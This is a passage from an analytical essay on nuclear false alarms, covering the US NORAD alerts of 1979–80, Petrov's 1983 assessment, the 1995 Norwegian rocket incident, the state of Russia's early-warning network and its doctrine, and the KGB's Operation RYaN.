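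The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter within days, in a message that Secretary of State Vance (1979) passed on. Brezhnev wanted such errors excluded "not 99 but all 100 per cent". No warning system sensitive enough to be useful can meet that standard. Press reports said nobody had told the president about the alert, which Brezhnev thought made matters worse. The Americans thought it showed that the filter had worked. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, interpreted the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the Soviets had reason to worry and was disturbed by American "complacency" about false alerts.

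### The telephone call to Brzezinski

Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff, tells the best-known story about these alarms in his memoirs, which the National Security Archive quotes. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked him to confirm the report and to check that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back and reported 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

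In Gates's story, exercise tapes caused the alarm, and Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), like many retellings, dates the call to 9 November 1979. According to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*, Brzezinski said in 2013 that it came on 19 November. Several details fit 3 June 1980 better. That alert began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington, SAC's displays showed 200 missiles and then 2,020, and bomber crews were starting their engines. Odom was listening to the conference and later called it "eerie". Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) also connects the call with the June alert.

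Brown's memos on the two alerts do not mention a call to Brzezinski, so the date of the call remains uncertain. If Gates's account is right in substance, Brzezinski was a minute from waking the president, who would still have had to hear the evidence and decide. Worryingly, Brzezinski was already convinced that the United States had to retaliate, although he could not see the sensor displays and the officers who could see them had grounds for doubt.

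### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD continually sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the missile counts would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD could not see the false counts because its own screens received the data by another route.

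The first error came on 28 May, when for six seconds SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles and the alternate command centre's showed 9,000. Nobody raised the alert, but NORAD began an investigation. The second error, on 3 June, lasted much longer. The timetable below follows Podvig's reconstruction from the Senate report, a memo by Brown and Budura's NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980). The sources differ on some details.

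| Washington time | Event on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | SAC's display has cleared; crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
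| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer moves up to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57–2:58 | The conference ends, then SAC's alert |

Officers had reason to doubt the displays because the sensors showed nothing, the command posts were receiving different numbers, and the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack. The Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's first memo to Carter on the June alerts, reports that the display at one point showed 220 ICBMs, all of which had already landed.

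If the error was so plain, it is hard to see why the alert lasted 33 minutes, slightly longer than an ICBM takes to arrive. Hart and Goldwater explained the threat assessment conference as the duty officer's way of ending the incident and making sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig calls this "way too generous", since NORAD had already judged the information false nine minutes earlier. Calling the conference also triggered further precautions, which is why an airborne command post took off after the warning had been discredited.

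NORAD then added a program meant to catch the error and returned its computers to the same configuration, hoping to reproduce it. The error recurred on 6 June, and the new program did not stop it. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, and its crews started their engines again. This time the conference lasted two minutes, but SAC continued its alert for another 13 minutes. Podvig finds it hard to justify both that delay and the decision to sound the alarm when everyone knew the system was producing false messages.

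Engineers traced the fault to the chip, although Brown later told Carter that they could not make it fail again in tests. NORAD changed the routine message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and added automatic checks for transmission errors. It also gave its officers a display of what they were sending to everyone else. The command posts kept a voice line permanently open to compare what they saw.

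SAC also changed its rule, which had required the duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. By Budura's account, SAC would now wait until NORAD reported medium or high confidence that an attack was under way, or until data directly from the sensors showed one. A corrupted message alone could no longer cause bomber crews to start their engines, but the threshold was still low because either source was enough.

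### Why the bombers reacted to every warning

In a second memo in June, Brown explained to Carter the old rule that SAC had to raise its bombers' alert on any missile warning. SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times in the 1950s and 1960s, but by 1980 the alert bombers waited on the ground and would survive an attack only if they took off before the missiles arrived. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, called raising their alert a "necessary consequence" of this, "however unlikely" the warning later turned out to be.

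The submarines did not change this calculation because they ensured that the United States could retaliate but did not protect bombers on runways. How readily a country takes precautions can therefore depend on its most vulnerable weapons, even when its arsenal as a whole is secure.

Brown thought the arrangement was an improvement, and told Carter that the precautions taken in June fell far short of the old airborne alert. But bombers already in the air did not depend on a warning to get off the ground. With the bombers on the ground, an error in a NORAD message could send dozens of crews running to their planes.

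Podvig sees a more general problem in SAC's behaviour, which is that having a person in the decision guarantees very little. If planners assume that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute, they will write that assumption into the checklists, and officers will apply it when they judge ambiguous data. On 3 June, officers gave a good deal of weight to a display of random numbers even though their sensors showed no attack.

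### The danger of ignoring a real attack

A false alarm can also lead to a missed attack if it makes people disbelieve the next warning. After the false alerts of June 1980, Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause "a real alarm to be ignored". The fear was reasonable, because once officers know that a display can show missiles that do not exist, it becomes weaker evidence of an attack. They should then demand more evidence before acting, which will slow their response to a real attack.

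The officers had recognised the false data well, but there was "an air of confusion" while they looked for its source. Hart and Goldwater worried that the officers might not have been able to deal with a real attack that began during this confusion, because stray data might absorb everyone's attention as the few useful minutes ran out. The senators were also unsure whether any checklist could cover every such case, or whether the training struck a good enough balance between following a checklist and using judgement.

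Podvig compares this scenario to what would now be called a cyberattack, in which an enemy feeds in false data to discredit the warning system. If officers treat corrupted data as a likely fault, they may miss an attack that begins with sabotage. Blair described the opposite error, in which officers mistake an ordinary breakdown for sabotage.

The direct links between sensors and command posts gave some protection against both errors, but they were incomplete. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles reported to all four command posts, while the radars that would track ICBMs reported only to NORAD. An officer at SAC who stopped trusting NORAD's messages would also have lost the radar evidence of an ICBM attack.

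### How close the alerts came to war

Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the June 1980 alerts brought the United States close to nuclear war. Their judgment is well supported. Officers doubted the warning within minutes, nobody called a missile attack conference, and SAC did nothing irreversible. The response was calm even though relations with Moscow were bad, six months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. UPI (2019) called a different alarm, in November 1979, one of the closer calls of the Cold War.

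In a memo to Carter, Brown took a graver tone than the public one. He called the situation "very serious" and said the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers, though he remained confident that the people using them would prevent an attack based on false information. He also advised that the repairs should attract as little publicity as possible.

Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks such confidence went too far. He argues that the same errors might have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation between the two countries. A missile test at that moment would have been unlikely. If the 147 possible threats had been spread at random over the eighteen months, the chance of one beginning during a 33-minute alert was about 1 in 160. A confrontation is the greater concern because it could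 last for weeks, so an alert during one would be less of a coincidence.

The November alarm was more dangerous than the June ones in one respect, because the false attack looked real. Officers could tell it was false because working satellites and radars detected no missiles. The lack of detections would have been much less reassuring if some of those sensors had been out of service or if officers had suspected sabotage.

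### Why keep the option to launch under attack?

The United States has kept the option to launch under attack partly because its submarines do not protect its silos. Hiding missiles is a way to avoid having to launch them quickly. The Carter administration took the danger to land-based missiles seriously enough to plan a $33 billion system for moving 200 new MX missiles among shelters, as the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the administration's nuclear papers recounts.

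A second reason is that the submarines depend on a fragile command system for their orders. The State Department's historians report that the false alarms increased the Carter administration's concern about command and warning. Carter signed a directive on the continuity of government on 30 June 1980 and one on the use of nuclear weapons in July.

According to the National Security Archive, Blair thought that writing launch under attack into the war plans in the late 1970s had weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was in progress or had already landed. False warnings have since been one of the main arguments for taking the Minuteman missiles off high alert, and for getting rid of silo missiles altogether. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina have argued for getting rid of them.

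An article in Warrior Maven defends the silos by noting that, in nearly forty years of seminars on nuclear weapons, its author had met nobody who knew of a president being asked in a missile attack conference to consider using one. This agrees with the Senate report, which says that no such conference had ever taken place by 1980. It is a good reply to the claim that the 1979 and 1980 alerts nearly caused a launch. It is a weaker defence of the option itself, because it depends on duty officers continuing to stop every false alarm before the president hears of it.

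The Mount Hebo alarm shows how weak that protection can be. The rules called for bringing in senior officials on a single radar's warning, with about five minutes left, and an officer chose not to follow them. The evidence from these two years is fairly reassuring about ICBM attacks, which leave more time to catch such mistakes, but not about attacks by submarine missiles. Because the American submarines at sea were safe, the critics have the better case against launching on a warning that nobody has had time to check.

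## The Soviet Union and Russia: the alarms of 1983 and 1995 and an unreliable network

The most detailed account of Soviet procedure suggests that Soviet leaders planned to wait until nuclear weapons had exploded on their own territory before launching. This is surprising because they had reason to fear a missed attack above all and to be ready to launch on thin evidence. They would have had less time than American leaders to check a warning, and worse equipment for checking it, and the United States knew where many of their missile silos were.

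### How the Oko satellites looked for missiles

The first Soviet warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), could not pick out a missile's plume against the surface of the Earth, so they had to look for it against black space. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, describes a stretched orbit that took each satellite from about 600 km above the Earth to nearly 40,000 km and back, twice a day. Near the top of one of those loops, high over northern Europe, the satellite's telescope pointed at the American missile fields across the edge of the Earth, so a climbing missile appeared against space.

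Each satellite had this view for about six hours a day, so four could cover the missile fields around the clock. The design called for nine, partly so that sunlight would not blind every satellite in view of the fields at the same time.

The low angle also reduced the glare from sunlight reflected off low clouds. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, believe that the sensors picked up only a narrow band of infrared light, one that the hot gases in a missile's exhaust emit strongly and the cold gases in the atmosphere absorb. The reflected sunlight had to cross a long stretch of air to reach the satellite, and the air absorbed most of it. The same air hid the missile until it had climbed at least 10 km, so the designers gave up roughly the first minute of warning to get fewer false alarms.

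Soviet planners also accepted that Oko would miss some attacks. The satellites could not detect launches from submarines, and the planners did not think such launches could destroy enough Soviet forces to justify the effort of detecting them.

Oko was unreliable from the start. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if it lost contact with the ground, and these charges destroyed 11 of the first 31. The military formally accepted the system for service in 1982, the year before it falsely reported an American attack.

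That report came shortly after midnight, Moscow time, on 26 September 1983. Forden and colleagues calculated that the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was then in line with Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the Sun beyond it. They suggest that high clouds above the base reflected sunlight into the telescope. Clouds normally scatter light in all directions, but near the equinox the angles allowed these to act as mirrors, so the viewing angle meant to suppress sunlight made it far brighter. The clouds were also too high for the air to absorb much of the reflection. As successive clouds caught the light, the computer reported one launch after another, five in all.

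This explanation is partly a guess, as its authors say, but it fits what is known of the official explanation. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. From 1984 the Soviet Union also kept a satellite over the Atlantic that viewed the same missile fields from another direction. Although both satellites used infrared, the Sun was unlikely to mislead them at the same time. Sensors of the same kind can therefore check each other if they are in different places.

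### What Petrov knew and reported

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge that night at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control centre about 70 km south-west of Moscow. The United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe, and Soviet intelligence officers were already searching for signs of a planned attack. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the satellites' warning was sound, and he had no authority to launch missiles himself.

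*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs the night partly from Petrov's interviews with the journalist David Hoffman. The computer first reported a single launch and, a few minutes later, enough launches to count as a "missile attack". The crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. But operators could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, and it did not confirm a launch.

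Petrov also doubted the alarm because he thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year, and expected any American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He knew that the system was new and had given false alarms before. He reported to the command centre of the early-warning army that the alarm was false.

Petrov thus judged that an attack was unlikely to begin with, and that a real one would seldom produce the signal he saw. The second judgement was riskier because it relied on a guess about American plans. An attacker might first fire a few missiles to blind the radars, as a rocket over Norway appeared to be doing in 1995.

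The picture was better evidence than the alarm because, although both came from the same satellite, the picture did not pass through the software that had made the mistake. According to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), the designers later removed this visual channel. They argued that highly qualified people had written and tested the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and might be swayed by emotion. Operators can still argue over a separate line that an automatic warning is mistaken, but they now have less evidence to support that argument.

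### The popular account and Podvig's objection

In the popular account, Petrov's decision prevented a nuclear war. Forden and colleagues came close to this view in a 2000 article, where they called the incident "all but disastrous". Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces who co-wrote the article, now thinks the danger has been "somewhat exaggerated".

One reason is that Petrov was near the bottom of a long chain of command. The computer had apparently sent its alarm to the General Staff before Petrov sent his assessment. Officers at the command centres of the warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff could all judge the alarm for themselves. Podvig finds no evidence that anyone at the top was prepared to treat it as a real attack, and thinks they would probably have recognised the error without Petrov.

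The larger reason is that the popular account assumes the Soviet Union was prepared to launch on warning. Podvig argues that geography made this impractical. His *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006) compares the warning each country could expect. In most of the attacks he considered, the United States would have confirmation from both satellites and radar 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia would have less time because American submarines can fire from much closer to it, with flight times of 15 minutes or less, and its radars stand close to the targets they protect. It might detect nothing until about 20 minutes before impact, and confirmation from a second kind of sensor might come with 15 to 17 minutes left, or only 10. In that time several leaders would have to confer, agree and get an order to the missiles.

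In the late 1960s, a Soviet government commission set up to settle a dispute between rival missile designers examined launch on warning and rejected it in favour of riding out an attack before retaliating. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union began moving to what Podvig calls launch from under attack, which meant launching missiles after the first warheads had exploded but before the rest arrived. Engineers strengthened the missiles and their equipment so that a missile could launch even after a warhead had hit a neighbouring silo.

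Soviet planners also needed fewer of their weapons to survive an attack than an outsider might assume. According to one document that Podvig cites, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The planners apparently considered this enough, which means they had a small *M* in the decision rule. Whether an arsenal is secure therefore depends partly on how much retaliation its owner thinks it needs. An owner who would lose 85% of its launchers could still wait if the remaining 15% were enough.

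The Soviet evidence is thinner than the American evidence. Podvig, who calls the record fragmentary, relies on a former official of the Soviet Military Industrial Commission, a book by the command specialist Valery Yarynich, memoirs and scattered documents. The Soviet Union never tried to explain its procedures to the United States. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015), neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever declared that it would wait for an attack to land before responding.

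Other specialists disagree with Podvig. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general writing for the Carnegie Moscow Center (2015), saw no reason to believe that either country had given up launch on warning, and described it as a decision leaders would make using data from the warning system. Podvig himself wrote in 2006 that Russia seemed to have the option of launching on warning in a crisis, once its forces were at high readiness.

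His argument is therefore strongest for an alarm that comes outside a military confrontation, as the 1983 alarm did. Petrov judged correctly under great pressure and could not have known what a mistake would lead to, but a mistake would probably not have been enough to start a war.

### The preliminary command and Perimetr

If leaders wait for explosions before ordering a launch, the first ones might kill them or cut them off from their forces. The Soviet Union addressed this danger by dividing the decision in two. According to Podvig, the forces physically could not carry out a launch order in peacetime. A warning could lead to a "preliminary command", which connected the system so that a launch order could get through. The launch order itself would come later and needed much stronger evidence.

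| Step | Who acts | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Warning computers, then officers at several command centres | A signal that the software classifies as a launch |
| Conference call | The General Staff's duty officer connects the political and military leaders | An alarm that officers have validated |
| Preliminary command | The leaders, through portable terminals called Cheget | A warning that the leaders find credible |
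| Launch order | The leaders, if they are alive and in contact | Confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory |
| Launch order from a reserve command post | Officers whom the preliminary command has authorised | Nuclear explosions, and the loss of both the leaders and the General Staff's central command post |

The call would probably have included the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Ryabikhin says that three officials hold the terminals today, and that at least two of them must provide a code to permit the use of nuclear weapons. Podvig is almost certain that the Soviet leader, unlike an American president, could not order a launch alone.

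Perimetr was the back-up for sending the launch order. If the normal links failed, crews could fire command missiles that would broadcast the order in flight, directly to the silos. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to judge the situation, although Western writers often call the system the "Dead Hand" and describe it as a machine that would retaliate by itself. Soviet officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, which they might have switched on in a crisis after telling the Americans, but the documents Podvig cites show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated that way. Ryabikhin mentions an unconfirmed report that artificial intelligence software runs the system, but says most of what people know about it comes from rumour. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimetr was still in service.

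These arrangements made waiting less dangerous. A leader who doubted a warning could wait without losing the ability to retaliate, because the preliminary command would preserve it. Nuclear explosions are also far better evidence of an attack than satellite or radar data, since a patch of sunlight cannot be mistaken for one. The leaders could even choose not to respond to an explosion if it seemed accidental.

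The drawback was that the first warheads would land. The preliminary command also carried risk. It made launching physically possible and gave officers at the reserve post authority that they did not normally have, so issuing it in a false alarm would have removed some of the barriers to a later mistake. Podvig says that the threshold for issuing it was "not prohibitively high". Nobody is known to have issued it in response to a false alarm.

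### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

A real rocket caused the best-known Russian alarm since the end of the Cold War. On the morning of 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It flew towards the North Pole, reached a height of about 1,500 km, and passed through the view of the Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk on the Kola peninsula. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was much larger than any previously launched from Andøya.

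Forden and colleagues compared the rocket's flight with that of an American Trident submarine missile and found that the two happened to be similar. The rocket's fourth stage climbed at a similar height and speed to a Trident burning its second stage. The third stage, which had burned out below the radar's horizon, coasted up into view behind the fourth, about as far back as a Trident's discarded first stage would be. The rocket also dropped its nosecone at about the same point as a Trident would.

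The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the route that missiles from the main American silo fields would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion there could have blinded the Russian radars just before a larger attack. Forden and colleagues thought it nearly certain that the radar's computers had raised an alarm.

Russia's Oko satellite system was at full strength that morning. Several satellites could view the American silo fields at once, and they detected no launches. Forden and colleagues infer that this persuaded the Russians that the rocket was probably not the start of a co-ordinated attack. The satellites could not rule out further Trident missiles, which may be why the Russians, according to later reports, followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

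Accounts differ on how far up the chain of command the alarm travelled. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his Cheget terminal to confer with military leaders. Forden and colleagues accepted in 2000 that Yeltsin had helped assess the alarm. In *Reducing the risk of accidental launch*, Podvig (2005) still thought that it had gone all the way to the top, and reported the Russian military's view that the system had worked as it should by stopping the alarm in time. By 2025 he no longer thought the alarm had reached Yeltsin. No knowledgeable and disinterested source had confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on the day of the launch, and there was some evidence that officials had shown Yeltsin the next day how one worked.

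The later account is more convincing because Yeltsin had an obvious reason to appear in command, and nobody without such a reason supports his story. If the later account is right, Barrett and colleagues lose the only case behind their estimate of how likely a leader is to launch, and under their method the estimate would rise from one in three to one in two. The estimate deserves little weight because it rises when the only near-miss is removed.

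Even if Yeltsin's version is accurate, the procedure allowed the leaders to issue only the preliminary command before any explosion, and no account suggests that they issued it. The case for alarm is that a harmless rocket closely matched a plausible attack.

### Whether a decaying network raises the danger

After 1995 Russia lost much of the equipment that had reassured it. A radar at Skrunda in Latvia, which faced the North Atlantic, closed in 1998, and most of the satellites failed and were not replaced. Forden and colleagues cited an American estimate that by 2000 the satellites could work for at most 17 hours a day. They concluded that the danger of nuclear war from a false alarm might be "greater today than ever".

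They argue that a sensor's silence is evidence against an attack only if the sensor is working. The hypothetical sensor described earlier gives no alarm in 5% of attacks and 99% of harmless events, so its silence cuts the odds of an attack by a factor of about 20. A dead satellite never gives an alarm, so its silence doesn't change the odds. If another rocket had fooled a radar in 2000, Russian officers might have had no second sensor to check the alarm against.

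Three years later, Podvig (2003) reached a different conclusion in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*. He agreed that the network was in serious decline. A fire at the satellite control centre in 2001 had left Russia without any warning from space for almost four months, and by December 2002 only two satellites were working. But he judged it highly unlikely that the decline had made an inadvertent launch more probable, and wrote that further decay was "very unlikely to increase the danger". He added that no problem connected with nuclear forces was small enough to discount.

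He first argues that launch on warning had never been the main Soviet plan. The network had always had gaps because it was meant to detect a massive attack, some part of which was bound to cross a working radar. The military thought that enough weapons would survive a smaller attack. It also expected a nuclear war to follow hours or days of tension, during which it could disperse and protect its forces. Finally, the network declined slowly and Russian officers knew all about the decline, so they had time to stop relying on the system.

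In the 2006 article, Podvig also argued that repairing the network could be dangerous. The probability of a mistaken launch depends on how often a convincing false alarm occurs and how likely leaders are to believe it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a poor system produces such an alarm once in 10 years and leaders would act on 1 in 1,000, while a better system produces one once in 100 years and leaders would act on 1 in 50. The better system is twice as likely to lead to a mistaken launch, with a chance of 1 in 5,000 a year instead of 1 in 10,000. Podvig thought that the highly regarded American system might carry this risk, and that a sudden Russian upgrade would raise confidence in the network faster than it improved performance.

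Smaller incidents support his claim that Soviet officers distrusted their equipment. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The radar reported a Chinese missile attack to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land, and nobody began the launch procedure. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty missile force command centres an order to go on combat alert. Officers at all but one recognised the mistake and did nothing.

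The crews in the second incident readily dismissed a false order, but they might also have hesitated over a real one. The Soviet system could tolerate that hesitation because it did not need a fast response, unlike a country that relied on launching its missiles before incoming ones hit.

Which position is right depends on whether leaders would launch before an explosion. If they would not, blind satellites cannot cause a mistaken launch, and Podvig is right. But he allowed in 2006 that they might launch on warning in a crisis. In that case, a working satellite that showed no attack could stop them, and Forden and colleagues have the better argument. Podvig replied that a lack of warning does no harm if nobody's decisions depend on it, and that leaders who trust their warning system may take greater risks in a crisis. His first point holds only if Russian leaders would ignore the system when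 they were most afraid, which is hard to know from outside.

### Russia's present network

Ryabikhin reports that Russia has replaced its obsolete radars with a new type, called Voronezh, which it builds on its own territory rather than in neighbouring states. Podvig underestimated this rebuilding programme in 2003, when he expected that Russia would never again have a radar network capable of providing early warning.

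Replacing the satellites has been harder. Hendrickx's *EKS* traces the satellite system of that name to plans announced in 1999 and a contract signed in 2002. The first satellite did not reach orbit until November 2015. Ryabikhin cites a Russian newspaper report that by the end of 2014 only two of the old satellites still worked properly, and they provided coverage for just a few hours a day.

Russia has launched six of the new satellites. *Early warning*, a page kept by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, listed four of them as possibly operational in January 2026. Four are thought to be enough to cover the likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten. Even the January count is doubtful, because outsiders judge a satellite's health by whether it still corrects its orbit. It may do so only every few months, so a long gap can mean either a failure or a late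 correction. The project's *Blog archive* lists a post of 28 December 2025 on the poor state of the satellites and another four days later suggesting that they "may not be dead yet".

The war in Ukraine has also physically damaged the network. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit the Voronezh radar station at Armavir in southern Russia, and a few days later Ukraine attacked another near Orsk. Both stations face south, away from the routes that American land-based missiles would take, so the attacks did little to reduce Russia's ability to detect an American strike. In November 2026 Ukraine struck a different kind of radar in the Smolensk region. According to Militarnyi's *Russians Turned MRIK-VKO Radar Station Toward Ukraine Before DIU Strike* (2026), Russian troops had turned it towards Ukraine to detect ballistic missiles, which made it useful in the conventional war.

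Such strikes could contribute to a false alarm or a missed attack. If a radar went silent during a confrontation with NATO, a Russian officer might take the silence for a sign of attack, as NORAD once would have. But after years of drone attacks, Russian officers might dismiss sabotage that preceded a real nuclear attack as another Ukrainian raid.

### What Russian doctrine now says

Russian doctrine has moved towards launch on warning, at least on paper. The 2020 version allowed Russia to use nuclear weapons on "receipt of reliable data" that ballistic missiles were attacking its territory or its allies. The 2024 version added reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles and other weapons. Neither condition requires the attack to be nuclear. The doctrine now also covers attacks like those on the radars. Ryabikhin wrote with relief in 2019 that Russia had rejected a proposal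 to treat an attack on its warning system as a sign of imminent nuclear attack. But the 2020 version included, among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, attacks on military sites whose loss would undermine a nuclear response.

Podvig reads the new wording as a clear sign that Russia might launch on data from the warning system alone. He also notes that a government may publish such a statement to make an attacker less certain, without changing its procedures. The geography that made launch on warning impractical is the same, and he thinks the basic procedure probably is too. Russia's conduct supports a cautious reading of the wording, since Ukraine's large drone attacks and strikes on warning radars have not provoked a nuclear response.

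The doctrine does not define "reliable" data. A false alarm from a sparse satellite network should do little harm if Russian officers still wait for explosions before launching. But if they now trust the network enough to launch on its warning, they have given up the main protection that, according to Podvig, kept the earlier alarms from becoming dangerous.

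## Operation RYaN: looking for signs of a planned attack

Satellites and radars could give Soviet leaders only minutes of warning. In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence tried to give them days by looking for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise attack. The programme was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, ordered the search. In May 1981 he told a KGB conference that the new Reagan administration was actively preparing for war and might strike first, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was declassified in 2015. In private he seems to have been calmer. Two months later he told the head of East German state security that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing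 to start a war", according to the historian Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020).

New American missiles made strategic warning more valuable. Soviet planners calculated that the Pershing II, due in West Germany in late 1983, would cut their warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. The missile's range was 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500 km. In February 1983 the KGB told its stations in NATO countries that seven to ten days would pass between a preliminary Western decision to attack and the attack itself. A spy who learned of the decision could therefore give much more warning than radar.

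The Board also thought that Soviet leaders had reason to see their arsenal as fragile. American simulations of the Soviet calculations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war aims required. That is still about 1,500 warheads. Podvig's evidence suggests that Soviet planners considered hitting 80 targets enough for retaliation, which would have required far fewer.

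### What officers had to look for

The signs on RYaN's lists fell into four groups. The examples below come from Miles.

| Kind of sign | Examples |
|---|---|
| Political and military | Unusually full car parks at government buildings; officials abruptly leaving dinners; troops receiving protective suits |
| Intelligence | More Western agents entering Warsaw Pact countries; Western embassies destroying documents in bulk |
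| Civil defence | Major blood drives; spot checks on fallout shelters; museums moving artefacts to safety |
| Economic | Large transfers to banks in neutral countries; mass slaughter of livestock |

These signs varied greatly in value as evidence of a planned attack. Embassies rarely destroy their files in bulk in peacetime, so mass file destruction would have been strong evidence. A blood drive was nearly worthless because hospitals need blood whether or not a war is coming, so its likelihood ratio was close to one.

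A long list also makes coincidences almost certain. The final version, which the Warsaw Pact services did not agree on until 1986, had 292 items. If each had a 1% chance of appearing for innocent reasons in any fortnight, independently of the others, officers would find at least one in about 95% of fortnights.

The instructions of February 1983 required stations to report every two weeks, even when they had nothing new. The KGB had never asked for such reports before. The requirement was sensible, since a careful search that finds nothing is evidence against an attack, but it depended on officers feeling free to report finding nothing.

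### Why officers sent reports they did not believe

Much of what is known about the KGB's London station comes from Oleg Gordievsky, an officer there who secretly worked for Britain and defected in 1985. According to the Board, none of the station's political officers who worked on RYaN believed a surprise attack was near. Two of them told the station chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the station might be partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters.

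The KGB station kept sending reports. In March 1984 its chief had an officer report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England. The station had taken the story from a British newspaper, but the report reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent a second urgent message after listening to the BBC. KGB stations did not usually give specific sources in their reports, so headquarters may not have realised that the information came from the British news.

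Moscow praised the station that month and singled out a report on a local blood donor campaign as especially interesting. The head of the programme called Czechoslovak reporting on the American civil defence agency "priceless", and KGB officials ranked the allied services by how well they met the requirement. Stations that missed their fortnightly report got reminders, but nobody seems to have been punished for raising a false alarm.

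A KGB officer in London therefore had good reason to report even weak signs of an attack, whatever he believed. KGB headquarters rewarded its stations for mistaken reports, whereas American duty officers filtered out their sensors' errors.

### A computer score for the danger of war

The KGB also tried to calculate when the United States might be tempted to attack. The Board describes a computer model, in operation from 1979, that compared Soviet and American power. It held 40,000 weighted items, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees fed it new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received the results every month.

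| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 100 | American power, a fixed value |
| 70 | The level that would give the Soviet Union a desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | The level at which it would be safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet score in 1984 |
| 40 | The danger level, below which the KGB and the military would tell the leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

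KGB analysts assumed that the United States might strike if it became decisively stronger, so they treated Soviet weakness as a measure of danger. Their score included no direct evidence of a planned attack. The assumption had some logic, but it meant that a stagnant Soviet economy could push the score towards 40 even if the Americans did nothing.

The report includes a claim, with its source redacted, that the Soviet Union would have attacked first within a few weeks of falling below 40. The Board itself thought the model was not tied to any military plans, and found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on it.

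Miles doubts that anyone relied on RYaN in 1983, when it was still a research project in a KGB institute. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" about it had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, considered it a waste of time. The disagreement may be partly because the name RYaN covered two things. The model the Board described compared the strength of two countries, while Miles's documents mostly concern a planned system for weighing the signs of an attack. The model could have been producing monthly scores when the planned system barely existed. Even so, Miles's evidence makes it unlikely that a computer raised the alarm in November 1983.

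### How the search could feed itself

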